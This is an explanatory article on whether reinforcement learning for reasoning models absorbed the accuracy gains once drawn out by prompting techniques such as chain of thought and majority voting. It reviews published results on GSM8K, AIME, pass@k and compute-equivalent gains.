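# Did training reasoning models absorb the gains that prompting used to unlock?

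## What prompting used to unlock, and how the gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it only to make these predictions, using an enormous body of text, which produces a *base model*. A base model continues whatever text a user supplies, called the *prompt*. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions. Since late 2024, they have also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to produce *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

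Between 2022 and 2024, researchers raised models' test scores considerably without further training. They left a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and instead changed the prompt, drew many answers rather than one, or wrote software around the model. *Elicitation* means getting a fixed model to show more of what it can do. A model's *default performance* is its score on a plain request under ordinary settings, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between that score and the best score anyone gets without changing the weights. An *elicitation overhang* is a gap that exists on the day of release but that nobody has yet found. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called gains of this kind "unhobbling" in 2024, because he thought the model already had the ability and the way people used it was holding it back.

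If training has closed this gap in reasoning models, a model's score at release is a roughly accurate measure of what it can do. But if a large gap remains, somebody could write a better program around the model months later and bring its scores to human level without changing its weights.

### The 2022 results

The technique that started all this is very simple. People had long prompted models with a few solved examples before the real question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps between each example's question and its answer. The model then wrote out its own intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering.

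The main test was GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of school-level maths word problems, most of which take several steps. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when the eight examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 56.9% when the same examples included reasoning. Codex, an OpenAI model, went from 19.7% to 63.1%.

The gains from chain-of-thought prompting depended on the content of the reasoning steps and on their coming before the answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so longer output alone might have explained the gains. To test this, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, a smaller Google model, print a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering. It scored 6.4%, against 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with a real chain of thought. With the reasoning placed after the answer,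 it scored 6.1%. Larger models benefited from chains of thought, while small ones mostly did not. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1% with them, while the 62-billion version tripled its score.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were optional. Its method added one sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step", and let the model write out its reasoning. A second prompt then fed that reasoning back and asked for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions rather than a base model, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems. This is a clear case of an overhang, because OpenAI already offered the model through its public interface and anyone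 with access could have typed the sentence.

There was no such gain on commonsense questions, and one of those results shows why baselines need checking. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues used a different closing phrase to extract the answer, the plain prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the 12.7% score, and therefore the 42-point gap, probably reflects answers in a form the scoring program could not read. On GSM8K, the same change of phrase moved the plain score by only two points, so the arithmetic gains are real.

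The third technique left the prompt unchanged. In the earlier two sets of experiments, the model always picked the most likely next token, giving one answer per question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) instead sampled 40 chains of thought per question, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. Correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while wrong ones go wrong in different ways, and the vote doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. The method raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% already included chain-of-thought examples, so this gain came on top of the first.

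The table below compares PaLM 540B's scores on GSM8K. The weights are the same in every row. Kojima and colleagues measured some of the scores and took the rest from the other two papers.

| How the model was used | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5% |
| Solved examples, answers only | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", majority vote | 70.1% |
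| Solved examples with reasoning, majority vote | 74.4% |

That is an elicitation gap of about 62 points, and the true gap may be larger, because an untried method might have done better. Wei and colleagues similarly argued that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The gains also overlap. Written examples beat the bare "step by step" sentence by 13.9 points without voting, but by only 4.3 points with it. So even in 2022, using more computation made the exact prompt matter less, at least for this model on this benchmark. Later methods such as Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers built for medical exam questions, combined the same techniques.

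A prompt could also raise a fixed model's score above a human's. One commonsense task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible (a soccer player catching a pass in an American football final is not). Wei and colleagues compared the models' results with the 84% scored by a sports enthusiast working unaided. Codex scored 71.7% with ordinary examples and 98.5% with chains of thought, and PaLM 540B went from 80.5% to 95.4%. Codex was already available through OpenAI's API, so this is an early *post-release crossing*, meaning that a released model first reaches a human reference score through better elicitation. It is a minor example, because the questions have only two possible answers, so a model can be right for bad reasons, and one enthusiast's score on a narrow task is a weak stand-in for human ability.

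### Three ways to measure a gap

The obvious measure is the score after elicitation minus the score before, in percentage points. But the possible gain shrinks as the starting score rises, so a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points.

An alternative is the *share of remaining errors removed*:

(after − before) / (100 − before)

The gain from prompting can be measured in percentage points or as the share of errors removed, and the two measures can show opposite trends. Suppose one prompt raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and another raises a later model's from 90% to 95%. The gain falls from 10 points to 5, but the share of errors removed rises from 25% (10 of 40 points) to 50% (5 of 10). Someone who tracked only points would report that prompting was losing its effect, even though the second prompt removed half of the later model's errors.

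This is the *ceiling problem*, and it affects nearly every comparison between old and new models. Reasoning models have much higher default scores on the benchmarks of 2022, so the gap in points there has to shrink, however much training absorbed. Applying the same arithmetic to the published results gives the following.

| Method, model and benchmark | Before | After | Points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
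| Examples with reasoning, PaLM 540B, GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 | 48% |
| "Step by step", text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 34% |
| "Step by step", text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 74% |
| Majority vote, PaLM 540B, GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% |
| Majority vote, PaLM 540B, MultiArith | 94.7 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 87% |
| Examples with reasoning, PaLM 540B, SingleOp | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0% |

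Majority voting on MultiArith gives the smallest positive gain in points but removes the largest share of errors. By contrast, SingleOp, a set of one-step problems, starts at almost the same score as the MultiArith row, but chain-of-thought examples don't improve it, presumably because a one-step problem has no steps to spell out. A high default score alone therefore doesn't show whether prompting could remove nearly all the remaining errors or none of them.

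The share of errors removed becomes unstable when accuracy is already high. On a 200-question test, going from 95% to 96% takes only two more right answers but removes 20% of the errors. Some errors may also be impossible to fix with any prompt. If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model scoring 95% has only two points of real mistakes left to fix.

The remaining measure, the *compute-equivalent gain*, is meant to be independent of the benchmark's scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to measure how much more training would produce the same improvement as an enhancement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the enhancement. If a model of the same family would need an estimated C′ of training computation to reach that score without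 the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

For chain of thought, they used PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 29.9% on GSM8K with chains of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% without them. Both versions trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about 9 times as much training computation. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training computation, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. However, their survey covers more than elicitation in the sense used here, because it includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights through extra training on a small dataset.

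A figure like 9 is uncertain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, chain of thought improved performance on seven of eight datasets by only as much as multiplying training computation by 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation failed. They attributed the smaller gains to the new tasks being less mathematical and to some of the PaLM models having seen too little training data for their size. Elsewhere in the survey, one method of extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning plus voting on a hard maths benchmark, and they conceded that some of these estimates looked implausible.

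The compute-equivalent gain can be large because the enhancement helps a lot or because extra training helps very little. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters raised PaLM's plain GSM8K score by only eight points, so almost any reasonably effective technique would have seemed equivalent to a large amount of training. Wei and colleagues also observed that chain of thought helps most on tasks where scale alone does little, so the gain is largest where it is hardest to interpret. It works better as a rough sense of magnitude than as a number to carry from one benchmark to another.

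None of the three measures includes the cost of elicitation. Davidson and colleagues put the running cost of chain of thought at up to ten times that of a bare answer, so a majority vote over forty chains could cost up to 400 times as much. The size of an elicitation gap depends on how much the evaluator is willing to spend, so two honest studies with different budgets can report different gaps for the same model.

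### Three claims about what reasoning training did

Suppose, then, that "Let's think step by step" adds almost nothing to a reasoning model. There are at least three stories about why.

The simplest explanation is *absorption*, meaning that training made the model do by default what people used to get from it by prompting, so the default score now includes the old gain. On this view, prompts stop helping whether the gain is measured in points or in errors removed. A strict version also predicts that the trained model's default score will be close to the best score that careful elicitation could get from the model before training.

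On the *displacement* view, prompt wording has lost its power, but the gap has moved to extra computation (more samples, longer reasoning) and to *scaffolds*, the programs that feed a model its context, run its tools and keep its notes. If so, someone who tests only prompts would miss the gap.

Another possibility is a *raised ceiling*, where training added abilities that no prompt could have drawn out of the earlier model. If so, the trained model should solve problems that its base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets or how good the prompt is. Much of the improvement would then be new rather than absorbed from prompting.

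These three explanations can all be partly true, for different tasks or even for the same one. The most frequently cited finding, that prompts no longer do much, is consistent with all three, so it can't distinguish between them. Researchers need measurements with more samples and better scaffolds to tell absorption from displacement, and a comparison with a heavily elicited base model to tell absorption from a raised ceiling.

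*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks under one fixed protocol. On eight model configurations with no reasoning budget (tokens allotted for a chain of thought), five techniques that ask for some kind of reasoning raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points over a direct question. On four configurations with reasoning switched on, no technique raised accuracy by more than 0.51 points, a difference too small to tell from chance.

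The ceiling explains little of this, because even the best configuration stayed below 70% on four of the ten benchmarks, which left plenty of errors to remove. But the two groups consist of different models, so the experiment does not follow any one model through reasoning training. The gain was also small in the group without reasoning. The standard chain-of-thought prompt added 4.41 points to a direct score of 48.27%, removing about 9% of the errors, whereas PaLM's chains of thought had removed 48% on GSM8K. Some of that difference must come from the questions, because multiple-choice tests of medical or scientific knowledge offer less to work out step by step than arithmetic does. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 300 papers in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, complain that across the field it is often hard to tell whether a reported gain comes from the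 prompt or from the structure of a particular benchmark.

Preet and colleagues took one answer per question and did not include voting, scaffolds or base models in the comparison. Their result fits absorption and the other two claims equally well.

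## How reinforcement learning makes step-by-step reasoning the default

If training absorbed the old prompts, it must be possible to move a prompt's effect into a model's weights. Researchers had a way to do this by 2021, before anyone published the "step by step" sentence. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) used a prompt to make a language model act as a helpful and polite assistant. The prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). A long prompt uses up part of the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and it requires computation every time. So the team fine-tuned the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it, and called this *context distillation*.

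The original model reads the prompt and an input, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A copy of the model reads the input alone and assigns its own probabilities. Training then adjusts the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the original's. In the notation of *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), the quantity to minimise is

average over x of KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p′(y | x) )

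Here t is the prompt, x the input, y the output, p the original model and p′ the copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. At zero, the copy performs as well without the prompt as the original does with it, which is absorption in the strict sense. Minimizing the divergence trains the copy to imitate the prompted model, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do better.

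Developers can still use this method to build prompts into a model. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) took system prompts (standing instructions placed before a user's request) that an outside procedure had optimised, and distilled them into small models in 50 training steps. In its tests, training on text the model itself generates worked better than the older form of the method, including on tasks unlike the training data.

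### Training a model on its own successful reasoning

Context distillation copies the prompted model's mistakes along with its good answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a filter in *STaR*. They used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. They put ten solved examples with reasoning in front of each of the 9,741 training questions, let the model write its reasoning and answer, and threw away every attempt that ended in a wrong answer. Then they fine-tuned GPT-J on the remaining attempts, used the improved model to write new reasoning, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

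The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to end on the right option gets through. The model also learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They then left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

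STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, nearly matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. It scored 35.9 points higher than GPT-J prompted with a few examples, but only 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. Most of the gain over prompting could therefore have come from practice on this kind of question rather than from reasoning.

The arithmetic results are harder to explain as absorption. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% right on sums of numbers with up to five digits. A model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps got 76.3%.

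Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that the STaR loop approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. STaR discards wrong attempts, while the method that later produced reasoning models also uses them in training.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its best-known algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a maths model and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of this kind of training. One step of it goes as follows:

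1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. In the usual set-up, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) spells out, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0.
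3. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. Training changes the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

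Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433 (dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does). Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The positive and negative advantages cancel out over the group. The same calculation for other groups of 8 gives this:

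| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

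Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes an unnecessary step in a correct answer more likely and a good step in a wrong answer less likely. Over thousands of problems, these errors should average out. If answers in which the model rechecks its arithmetic are correct more often than answers in which it doesn't, rechecking gets a positive advantage on average. The model can then pick up the habit even though nobody asked for it in the prompt or rewarded it directly. It can learn to write longer answers in the same way, if longer attempts succeed more often.

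To keep the model from changing too quickly, the algorithm clips each update so that one batch can't shift a token's probability too far. It can also penalize the model for drifting from a fixed reference model, although many developers leave this penalty out.

When all 8 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16). If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that falls to about 1.6%. RLVR therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already sometimes do. However, practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one enough that the model starts learning from it too.

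### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and that this taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch to another approach when one wasn't working. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer.

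The main evidence came from AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, scored 12% in the post's text and 9.3% in its table. OpenAI gave no score for o1 before its reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much that training helped. OpenAI also ran o1 at the highest setting for computation per answer, which may be more than an ordinary user would get, and left out the details of the algorithm and the rewards.

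### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek published much more. In *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on human-written reasoning. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 sampled answers per problem. Average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the error rate fell by about 74%.

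Accuracy improved most on the harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. This is what one would expect if a model must sometimes succeed for training to work, since a model that starts at 55% has plenty of both successes and failures to learn from.

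The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, which meant putting the reasoning inside a pair of tags. Neither part rewarded long reasoning or checking, but the average response still grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues also counted words that tend to go with self-correction, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found 5 to 7 times as many by the end. An intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over its steps from the beginning.

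Guo and colleagues overstate the model's role when they describe this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The rise in self-correcting words is also hard to interpret, because longer responses contain more of every word. The word "wait" is better evidence of a new habit. It was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000, around the time the limit was doubled, but longer responses alone would not explain why one word was so rare for thousands of steps.

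R1-Zero's training prompt also complicates the idea that the model reasons without being asked. Every problem came inside a template stating that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. Training changed how much the model did with this request. With the same template, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% for the base model to 77.9% at the end of training.

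DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, was trained more fully to reason without being asked. Guo and colleagues sampled many responses from a partly trained model and kept only the correct ones, as STaR had done on a much smaller scale. This gave them about 600,000 examples of reasoning. In the examples they published, the response comes straight after the question and opens with reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and included no reasoning for very simple messages such as "hello", so the model also had examples of when to skip it.

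The intermediate versions make it possible to see roughly what each kind of training contributed:

| Version | Training | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Text prediction only | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | Base model, then a few thousand reasoning examples | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
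| R1-Dev3 | Base model, then about 800,000 mixed examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | R1-Dev3, then more reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

Surprisingly, training on a few thousand examples, with no reinforcement learning on the model itself, gave R1-Dev1 43 of the 62 points that R1-Zero had gained. The examples were R1-Zero's correct answers, rewritten to be more readable, so they were themselves a product of reinforcement learning. But once they existed, the base model could learn most of the habit from them with little training. This suggests that the base model, V3-Base, already had much of the necessary ability. Guo and colleagues say its training data contained a lot of reasoning text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

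### How much the training was worth

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to produce the same improvement without it. Epoch fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute and used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. Estimates across several benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of around 10-fold.

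This is very close to the 9-fold gain that Davidson and colleagues calculated for chain-of-thought prompting with PaLM. The match doesn't show that training absorbed exactly what prompting used to give, because the two figures come from different benchmarks and different generations of models, and both could easily be off by a factor of several. Epoch AI also had to assume that o1 was developed from GPT-4o, and it called parts of its own method "quite suspicious".

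Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without a long chain of thought, and Epoch AI assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and found that the training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, a tenfold total would be roughly threefold from each. This split probably overstates training's share, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with long reasoning switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

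DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took relatively little compute, about 20% of the amount used to train its base model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Developers quickly increased the compute for reasoning training, so that share is a poor guide to later models. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as its predecessor, o1.

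The gains were also uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement from reasoning models. Benchmarks with little improvement included a creative writing test and a game of guessing where a photo was taken. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this is because developers find it easier to train on tasks with checkable answers. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of their training data because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is right.

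### What stays outside the weights

RLVR scores each answer separately and never combines several into one, so we would expect majority voting to still help after training. On AIME it did, raising R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% (Guo and colleagues give the number of samples as 16 in one place and 64 in another). Voting removed 40% of the remaining errors, close to the 41% it removed for PaLM on GSM8K in 2022. In OpenAI's table, voting over 64 samples raised o1 from 74.4% to 83.3%, which removed 35% of the errors.

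For GPT-4o, the same vote only raised the score from 9.3% to 13.4%, removing less than 5% of the errors. Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, which rarely happens with a model that is right 9% of the time. Reasoning training therefore made voting more useful on this exam. On GPQA Diamond, however, voting only raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%.

The reasoning text also stays outside the weights. To remove the need for it, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a model follow instructions and write out its working, then fine-tuned the same model to give the final answer directly from the question, without the instructions or the working. RLVR keeps the working and makes it longer. The average maths example in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data runs to about 6,100 tokens, and R1 produces reasoning on that scale each time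 a user asks a maths question, whether or not they want it.

In 2022, users had to ask for a chain of thought and could decide whether it was worth the extra tokens. A reasoning model generates those tokens by default, so its standard scores include reasoning that older models did only on request. Comparing the default scores of GPT-4o and o1 is therefore partly a comparison of a short answer with a long one.

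## How much of the trained gain the base model could already produce

RLVR can only reinforce answers that a model already gives sometimes. Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether this training also lets a model solve problems that its base model never would. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as being able to solve a problem.

### Pass@k

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

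pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A model can therefore have a very low score with one attempt per problem and a high score with 256.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers (at least k of them), count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

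C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 1 answer out of 512 is correct. Exactly half of the groups of 256 include it, so the estimate of pass@256 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 1/512 into the first formula would give 39%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The second formula is unbiased, which means its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

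A high pass@256 shows that correct answers exist among the model's outputs, but a user still needs a reliable way to find them. If the model solves a problem only once in 256 attempts, the right answer is mixed in with 255 wrong ones. For a programming task, good tests can identify it. An ordinary maths question has no such check, and majority voting fails because any wrong answer that appears twice beats a right answer that appears once. Picking an answer at random brings the score back to pass@1.

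### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths, programming and visual problems. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

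The table below follows Qwen2.5-7B through training. The Omni-MATH scores are for olympiad-level problems that Yue and colleagues held out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
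| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k at larger k falls, because the latter also depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With ten attempts per problem, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. RLVR seems to push models towards the first pattern. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

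Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Based on the probabilities the base model assigned to them, the trained model's responses were typical of what the base model was already likely to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve.

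The probability test is limited evidence because it covered only two problems. In the run shown in the table, each step used 128 problems from a training set of 2,000, so the model had seen each problem about 29 times by step 450. Some of the narrowing may come from that repetition.

The results also suggest that training absorbed only part of the available gain. After 450 steps, the trained model's single-attempt score on Omni-MATH was still about 41 points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts. If the base model's pass@256 is the size of the overhang, training had used less than a third of it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points.

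### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model can also reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time, and 1,024 guesses about 64% of the time. Language models don't guess at random, but a single success in a thousand attempts is weak evidence of ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by reading the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had solved seven of the hardest ones. One was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had at least one sound solution for four out of six. This suggests that most of the base model's successes were real, but the sample is very small.

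Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought and the final answer are both correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each chain several times, and compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

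Training made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets, because the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. It brought no improvement on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained only maths problems with whole-number answers. The result also depends on the judge, which is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and so may favour the long, explicit style of reasoning models. Because the measure requires complete reasoning, a short solution that skips steps can fail even when the idea is right.

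Wen and colleagues also explain why training on final answers alone should improve the reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's reasoning chains are sound, that sound chains end in the right answer 90% of the time, and that flawed ones do so 10% of the time. Then 26% of all answers are right. Under GRPO's formula, a sound chain gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36, so training makes sound chains more common. This works as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But the argument shows only the direction of the change, and the example assumes a base model that already reasons soundly 20% of the time.

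Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025), a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also point to *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent programming problems. A model can hardly pass a full set of program tests by luck, so guessing can't explain much of that lead. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with different models on an earlier version of the same programming benchmark. The outcome probably depends on the training run, and the claim that RLVR never adds anything looks too strong.

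### Skills built from smaller ones

Training might create a new ability without teaching the model any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that errors compound across steps. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem 0.3^5 of the time, or about 0.24%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 0.7^5 of the time, or about 17%, which is about 70 times as often.

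Researchers invented four algebraic systems that the models could not have seen before. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Before this training, the models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. Afterward, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate within that 22.6% was about 60%.

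Zero successes in 128 attempts means that the true rate is probably below 2.3%, so a rise to 60% isn't just sampling luck. Wang and colleagues call it a new capability, but whether it counts as one depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Two people who sampled it 128 and 1,024 times would often disagree about whether it could already solve the problem, even though they would agree about how training changed the probabilities.

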